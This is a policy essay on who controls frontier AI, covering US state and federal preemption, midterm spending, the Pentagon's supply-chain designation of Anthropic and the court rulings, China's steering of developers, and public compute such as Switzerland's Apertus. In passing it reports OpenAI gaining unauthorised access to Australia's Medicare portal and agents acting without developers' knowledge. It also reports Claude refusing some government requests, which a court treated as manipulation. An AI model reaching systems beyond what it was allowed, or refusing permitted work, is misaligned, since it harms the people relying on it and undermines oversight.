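Most American law on frontier AI is state law, which Congress can override, or "preempt". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws by implication. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the agency has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

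Political and legal pressure has done more than federal preemption to stop or weaken state AI laws. Utah's HB 286, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53 and passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 and plans to bring the bill back. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

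In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version adds audits for AI systems that help build new models. By early December she had not published the full text, and no federal law on frontier developers had passed. The White House accord of September remains voluntary.

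Industry wants one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group assumes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate in December, that conflicting rules cost small companies most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, at the same debate, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's outline meets Fiefia's objection but not Schruers's, since Illinois, which has its own frontier AI measure in SB 315, could still differ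 from California.

### What governments do not find out

In June 2026 OpenAI gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until 10 September, at least ten weeks later, so it could not investigate, punish or forbid the access before then.

Even if OpenAI knew at the time, a law like California's SB 53, which has a 15-day reporting deadline, would probably not require it to report a break-in that hurt nobody. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Any report would also go to California, not to the Australian government. Australia would need its own law, with a broader definition, for companies that operate there.

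A reporting deadline does not help if the company is unaware of the incident. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic found its own three cases only by searching old records.

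Public ownership would help with part of this, because a government with directors on OpenAI's board could ask for the records without waiting for a report. But if the company's managers had not noticed the break-in, those directors would have had no account of it to read. If they had learned of it, they might have kept quiet, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its estimate of deaths from a reactor accident. The directors would also have been American, so Australians would have depended on the US government to tell them, instead of on OpenAI as they do now. Regulators who can inspect a developer's computer logs, and who share what they find with other countries, would address more of the problem than a change of owner.

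### Lobbying and the EU's postponement

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed most of them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, had asked for a pause a year earlier.

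That sequence fits Lindblom's theory that governments hesitate when business warns of lost investment. It does not prove that lobbying caused the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and the American government was pressing for looser rules. The delay did not apply to the duties of frontier developers, which the Commission began to enforce on time. The amending law also added a prohibition on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

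In the United States, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had unusual access to the president, so his lobbying probably influenced the decision, though the administration had its own reasons to want exports. By November 2026, members of both parties were trying to write stricter export controls into the annual defence bill.

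### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in the midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

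Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still open, and ten of Public First's 17 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

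The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat may have served as a warning to other legislators. The race also led OpenAI's employees to protest so strongly that Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

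Individual donors spent far more than either network. Musk put more than $445 million into the elections. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats still won both chambers of Congress, many of them after campaigning against technology companies. This much money was not enough to decide the election, but the result doesn't clearly show whether money can buy AI policy, because the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and voters had other reasons to be angry.

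The spending also did not reliably buy support from the candidates who won. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state regulation of AI. Voters in forty-three cities also decided directly to restrict data centres, which gave residents a veto over new compute they did not own.

### Laws that passed anyway

Defenders of regulation can point out that companies have often lost. The trade group opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill in committee and asked the governor to veto it in May 2026, but he signed it. SB 53 passed a year after SB 1047 failed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original AI law, both won seats in Congress in November.

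Companies have also backed some of the laws that bind them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul agreed on the weaker version. Neither law would let officials stop a release. The companies could accept these laws probably because they already published safety plans. The common suspicion that large companies welcome rules small competitors cannot afford seems less likely to apply here, because the $500 million threshold exempts small competitors from the main duties.

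The split between developers helps regulators, because a legislator who angers one group of AI donors can seek support from another. But legislators who do this are less independent than they appear. Wiener and Rutinel will help write rules for Anthropic, and both won with help from a group that Anthropic's chief executive funds.

Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and at least 259 in the House, where overriding a presidential veto takes 290 if every member votes. Even if every Democratic senator voted for the FRONTIER Act, it would need four Republican votes, and Leading the Future could stop it by keeping 41 senators opposed. These obstacles come from the American constitution and the Senate's rules, and a bill to buy the companies would also face them.

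## Case reports: government pressure without ownership, in the United States and China

A federal law on AI usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a president can press a developer much faster by cancelling its contracts, restricting its exports or making informal requests. In 2026 the American government used all these methods on companies it did not own, and China's government has long directed private technology companies. These cases show that a state can have considerable control over companies without holding shares in them. That control is democratic only if officials act under laws that the public can change, and if somebody can stop officials who act outside those laws.

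### What the Department of War wanted from Anthropic

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

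That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put such a clause into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

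On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without.

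Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban could have been much worse for Anthropic than Trump's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic depends on them for compute and for nearly half its sales. Taken literally, Hegseth's post could have closed a company in which the government didn't own shares or have a vote.

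On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum he wrote after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In a 4 March email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract, he wrote, "I think we are very close here".

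### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she gave final judgment for the company on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers sabotage by "an adversary". She held that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated matters. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off from outside. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model,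 but argued that it could not trust the company to update the model honestly.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give such an order. She also stressed that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the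 supplier's motive, because a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military expected it to (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, rather than for its opinions (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

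The two courts also relied on different facts. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that its two limits existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. Katsas emphasised that Claude had refused some requests from government users. One known case dates from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

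A department that cannot predict when a weapon will fail to fire has a serious problem. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading the secretary could probably designate any of them, and would be free to choose whom to exclude.

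Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. They do not let other agencies carry out Trump's order, or let Hegseth stop contractors from buying Claude for other purposes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

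### A company's veto or a government's revenge?

Supporters of the department say that an elected government was resisting a veto by a private company. Voters cannot remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

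This is a good argument for dropping Claude, which Lin agreed the department could do. It doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using it, or why a company that makes boots for the army could not use Claude for its accounts.

A supplier's refusal is also a veto only if nobody else will sell. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Friedman thought that having several possible employers protects a dissenter, and having several private developers protected the government in the same way. If all the developers had refused the same use, the department's complaint would have been much stronger.

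Anthropic's supporters say the executive punished a supplier for speaking out and then looked for a legal reason. Seventeen former security officials made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in October, warning that the ruling lets any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed it, which supports their argument.

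Such punishment also affects what the public can learn, because voters and legislators depend on developers to say what their models cannot do safely. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage debate about those limits. A company that saw Anthropic lose contracts for saying that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons might not disclose doubts about its own models.

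The first reading fits the narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, and the second fits the wider bans that Lin struck down. But neither side was asking voters to decide about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits in a contract, and the department wanted to rely on existing law, which Anthropic considered out of date. Congress could pass limits that bind every supplier and every secretary of war, or decide that none are needed. Either way, the country's policy would depend less on which company had the contract.

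### Soft nationalisation

AI governance researchers use "soft nationalisation" more broadly than R Street does, to cover the many policies that can give a government more control over an industry's direction, effects and uses without taking full ownership. They expect the American government to add such policies one by one as its security worries grow, and to take companies over only as a last resort.

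| Instrument | What it lets the government do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set terms for suppliers and their subcontractors | The "all lawful uses" clause |
| Export controls | Decide which foreigners may buy chips or use models | Limits on Nvidia's sales to China |
| Emergency production powers | Demand information, or put the state's orders first | Safety reports that President Biden required from developers in 2023 |
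| Access before release | Test a model and raise objections before the public gets it | The executive order of June 2026 |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the last of these as state access without formal state control. The order invited developers to give the government access to frontier models for testing before release, through a voluntary 30-day process, but did not create a licence for them. Several AI executives nevertheless reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch.

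The government went further with Anthropic's Fable 5 and had access to it temporarily restricted, although Anthropic had already judged the model ready for release. Officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards, but they gave no evidence or details. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

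Federal officials held back two models without any law banning their release, in effect using a power that state legislators had failed to obtain. California's governor had vetoed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York's had signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to drop a similar ban. The federal officials may well have been right about the danger, but outsiders cannot judge, much as they could not judge the Atomic Energy Commission's secret accident estimates. Courts also have nothing to review when a company agrees to a request, whereas Anthropic could sue over Hegseth's designation because it was a decision he had signed.

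Informal control also gives influence to whoever has the officials' attention. The warning about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon's cloud division. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Its concern may have been honest, but a regulator with published procedures would have to ask about that conflict of interest.

The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will end up like defence contractors, privately owned but bound to the state by security clearances, reporting duties and priority for government orders in a crisis. In its view, formal nationalisation would require a crisis or a sudden leap in AI capabilities, partly because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation and the constitution. The administration owns part of the chipmaker Intel, but it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 without owning any of the company.

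### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

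The D.C. Circuit had upheld Anthropic's exclusion four days before the signing. A company invited to the White House that week had good reason to sign, so the accord was perhaps less voluntary than its text suggests. It may still produce useful audits, but Congress did not vote on it, and a company that breaks its promises risks only the president's displeasure. A president could enforce the accord against critics but not supporters, and the next president could ignore it.

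### How China directs private developers

Most of China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are also private. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering" and argues that a government with so many ways of influencing companies has little need to seize them.

The most direct of these is registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions and tries a sample of 1,000 on the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95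 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so here too officials have more power over release than over research.

The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. A party committee in a private company has no formal right to do this, but it gives officials a channel to managers and staff.

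Small shareholdings also give the Chinese state formal rights. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund and other state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. State-backed investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba. These stakes are close to golden shares, since they bring the state almost none of the income but give it a seat on the board.

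Finally, the state provides money. A national fund for AI started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That March, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the developer Zhipu. A company that hopes for such funding has a reason to work on what officials want. But this influence has limits, since DeepSeek built the models that made it famous with money from its founder's hedge fund.

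These instruments let officials direct companies as well as restrain them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, although many engineers preferred Nvidia's. American officials can stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China but would find it much harder to tell Google which chips to buy.

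Chinese developers still have some bargaining power. The Cairo Review points out that a government takeover of a laboratory could drive away its best researchers and slow its work, even if the laboratory had privileged access to state compute. This fits Lindblom's analysis, since officials' power to make a company obey does not let them command innovation.

### Who can overrule the officials

American and Chinese officials use some of the same methods to pressure companies, and private investors own most of the companies in both countries. The countries differ much more in what happens when someone objects to the pressure.

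| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A judge blocked the president's ban within a month | Companies can sue agencies, but the courts accept the party's leadership |
| Legislature | Congress wrote both supply-chain laws and can amend them | The National People's Congress has never voted down a bill in full session |
| Press | Reporters covered the contract dispute while talks continued | Censors can remove reports that embarrass the leadership |
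| Elections | Voters took both chambers of Congress from the president's party in November 2026 | Voters cannot remove national leaders |

China's government can veto public AI services and steer what companies build, which gives it more power over AI than any American regulator has. If state control were enough for democratic control, China would have more democratic control of AI than the United States. Chinese leaders do sometimes respond to public anger, as when they abandoned most Covid restrictions within weeks of the protests of November 2022. But citizens had no way to compel that change, and the police detained some of the protesters.

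The American checks are weaker in practice than the table suggests. Judges are reluctant to overrule the military during a war, as the D.C. Circuit was in April. Few voters can have been thinking about procurement law when they chose between parties in November. Congress can change that law only if it knows how officials are using it. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. If a committee asked OpenAI why GPT-5.6 was late, the White House might therefore help write the answer.

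## Case reports: public compute and publicly built models

A government that depends on private AI developers can threaten, pay or try to persuade them, or it can build some AI of its own. Several governments already own supercomputers used to train AI models, and Switzerland has used one to train a language model that anyone can download. These projects are the closest thing to a test of the public option, in which the state offers its own AI without taking over private companies.

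### What a public option is for

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, compare a public option to the postal service, which serves everyone and gives private carriers a standard to beat. A public model would set a standard for price, quality and conduct. If a public agency trained a decent chatbot without taking people's work against their wishes, companies would find it harder to claim that this is impossible. Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority's prices to serve as a similar yardstick.

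A public option also gives people an alternative to private companies. A court or a school that disliked a company's new terms could move to the public service, and a government could regulate the company more firmly if the country did not depend on it. A September 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, also argues that officials who build AI themselves can better judge what companies try to sell them.

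Sanders and colleagues want Congress to create an agency that trains general-purpose models and sells access at a reasonable price, while companies make most of the specialised products. They suggest an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. Elected politicians would oversee how training data is chosen, how the model's behaviour is corrected and whose interests come first when they conflict.

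They also worry about elections, writing that a technology people rely on every day can't be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". The concern is fair, but democratic control requires that a new majority can change the agency's direction. Public broadcasters face the same conflict, and the better ones handle it by letting parliament write the charter while keeping ministers out of editorial decisions.

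### How Switzerland built Apertus

The Apertus model (Latin for "open") came out in September 2025. Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which belongs to ETH Zurich and runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

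Researchers at the two universities lead the project. Parliament approves the universities' federal funding four years at a time, and the government appoints the board that supervises them. Swiss voters can force a referendum on most federal laws, but they had no vote on building the model because a training run is not a law.

Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and cost roughly 100 million francs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips, and estimates that the run used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost about $18 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and data preparation. The run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic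 risk and a fifteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

The team trained it on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. The team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, and removed the same sites from older collections made before the owners objected. It also changed the training method to keep the model from memorising and repeating passages word for word. The team published the code, data recipes and intermediate versions along with the finished model, so outsiders can check these claims, which they cannot do for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude.

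The team was open about how it made its choices, but this did not give citizens a part in making them. For controversial subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles and then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each one. On average, 97.3 per cent of those who took a side agreed. But hardly anyone would oppose "preventing harm" or "respectful communication", and the survey offered no alternative charter. A second task, which asked people to rank the principles, was more revealing. They put facts and sound reasoning first and ranked supporting collective decisions low. The initiative plans to open the charter to wider participation.

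### How good it is and who uses it

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with models that anyone can download. On a group of language tests, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5 per cent before fine-tuning, about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3 and behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 69.8. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects, it scored 65.2 per cent, while OLMo 2, another fully open model with less than half as many parameters, scored 71.9. Its strongest results were on multilingual tests, and on one it beat every other model in the comparison.

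Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the original large model is still well behind downloadable models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds on Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, did better, but its answers still strayed too far from the sources, and Liip has not used it for clients.

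Part of the gap results from the public model's good conduct. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open model has to do without some data and that this affects performance. The public model is less useful as a yardstick if companies can say that it is worse because it follows the rules.

Still, Apertus has had more than four million downloads, though a download may never become a working service, and its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with a version of the smaller model that Artificialy adapted, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in many languages and does not want to send them to a foreign company. CSCS (2026) describes how Bajour, a news site in Basel,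 uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Friedman thought a state owner would obstruct this sort of check on public officials, but the state could not easily do so here because Bajour runs its own copy of the model.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private frontier models. But the next version, due in 2027, will be the largest that the team can train on its own machine, Alps, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Other scientists cannot use the hours that the team takes on Alps, and the project's community lead admits that people argue about this.

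### Public supercomputers elsewhere

Other governments have mostly bought computing power and left researchers and companies to decide what to build with it.

| Programme | Owner | Capacity | Public money | Users, and who allocates time | What citizens can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | ETH Zurich, through CSCS | 10,752 Nvidia chips | About 100 million francs | Researchers; CSCS, after scientific review | Parliament's four-year university budget |
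| EU AI factories | The EU and host countries | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €10 billion for supercomputers and factories, 2021–2027 | Researchers and companies, especially small ones; EuroHPC and host countries | National and EU budgets |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Mostly private consortia | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | A €20 billion fund | Companies and researchers; owners and public funders would share the capacity | The size and terms of the subsidy |
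| National AI Research Resource, United States | Federal agencies and private donors | Shares of existing machines, and cloud credits | $2.6 billion over six years proposed in 2023; the pilot began without it | Researchers and teachers; the National Science Foundation and other agencies | Congress's budget for the agencies |
| CalCompute, California | The state, probably through its university | None at its creation | None in the law that created it | Researchers and public-interest projects; rules not yet written | Some appointments to the planning group |
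| AI Research Resource, Britain | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge run it with state funds | 5,448 Nvidia chips at Bristol, about 1,000 Intel ones at Cambridge when it opened | £225 million for the Bristol machine | Researchers and small companies; the state research funder | Ministers' spending plans |

The European programme is the largest. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, co-owns supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, and each owner allocates part of the computing time. Its biggest model-building project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has more than 10 million chip-hours on four machines. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) support public AI in *Position* but concede that the programme's models so far are unremarkable compared with the best downloadable ones. They blame earlier projects for splitting computing time among many national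 languages, which left none with enough to build a frontier model.

The gigafactories would be much bigger but less public. Under the European Commission's plan, governments would pay about a third of the capital cost and private investors the rest. Investors will want paying customers, so a "European" gigafactory might mostly rent chips to whoever pays most.

In Britain, an election did change the programme. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AI Research Resource. In January 2025 it promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Voters could hardly have predicted either decision from the campaign.

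CalCompute is the smallest scheme, but it reserves a larger role than any other programme for people who are neither scientists nor officials. California's SB 53 also created a 14-member group to design this public computing cluster by January 2027. Leaders of the legislature appoint six members, three to represent labour organisations and three to represent consumers and other public interests. The group can only write a plan, and the legislature still has to pay for the cluster.

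### Nine days of private spending

The five largest owners of AI compute made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. The quarter has 92 days, so they spent

$230 billion ÷ 92 = $2.5 billion a day.

The EU's gigafactory fund, announced in February 2025, is worth about $23 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The five companies spend that much in about nine days. In January 2023, an American task force proposed $2.6 billion for six years of the National AI Research Resource, which the companies spend in 25 hours. Britain's Bristol machine, which opened fully in July 2025, cost roughly $300 million, or less than three hours of the companies' spending.

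Some of the companies' money goes on buildings and equipment that have little to do with frontier AI, and they rent much of their capacity to other businesses. But even if only half of their spending counted, the gigafactory fund would cover just 18 days of it. The chips in Alps are comparable to Nvidia's H100, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, nearly 160 times as many as Alps has. That many chips, working as efficiently as the Swiss ones, would complete the main Apertus training run in three and a half hours.

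A public laboratory doesn't need to match all of the private companies' compute, because they use much of it to serve hundreds of millions of customers. But a government that wanted to train frontier models would still need a budget more like one for defence than one for science.

### Public machines with private parts

Blick reports that Schlag justifies a Swiss model partly by the risk of losing access to foreign ones, and cites the American restriction on Claude in June 2026. Alps doesn't remove that risk, since its chips are American too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, and left Switzerland off the list of 18 allies that could buy freely. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Even so, a supercomputer gives more security than a subscription, because a company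 can cut off a hosted model overnight, while the chips in Lugano would have kept working even if Washington had refused to sell Switzerland more.

The Swiss team also used private developers' models to train Apertus. A model from Alibaba scored how well Apertus's answers followed the Swiss charter, and a model based on Meta's Llama scored answers on less controversial subjects. Alibaba and Meta cannot take back the copies the team has downloaded. But the Alibaba model's scores shaped how a Swiss public model handles moral and political questions, and voters might well want to know why the team used a Chinese company's model for this.

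Running a model for the public is a separate expense from training it. Tan and colleagues point out that published weights, the parameters of a trained model, do nothing by themselves and that somebody has to pay for the chips needed to answer each question. Anyone can chat with Apertus through a nonprofit called the Public AI Inference Utility, which depends on donated computing time. More than ten providers offer the model, including Swisscom, a telephone company that is 51 per cent state-owned. In America, Nvidia promised $30 million and Microsoft $20 million in computing time and other support to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. A public option that runs on gifts from the companies it is supposed to discipline is weak, because the donors can stop giving.

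### Who decides what the machines do

Elinor Ostrom studied how fishermen, farmers and villagers manage shared resources without selling them or handing them to the state. She found that lasting arrangements tend to follow certain principles. For example, most people affected by the rules can help change them, and those who monitor use answer to the users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her principles to AI. The American resource falls short of them because officials decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets. EuroHPC fits Ostrom's principle of nested organisation well, with national centres inside a European body, but it too gives users little power over the rules.

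Giving users more power would not necessarily give it to the public, though. The users of a supercomputer are scientists and start-ups. If they ran it, they might allocate time sensibly and still ignore translators who are losing work to their models. Dahl's plan for workers to govern their own firms had the same limitation. CalCompute's mix of researchers, unions and consumer advocates deals with this better than a users' assembly would, provided its members can still influence the allocation rules after they have written the plan.

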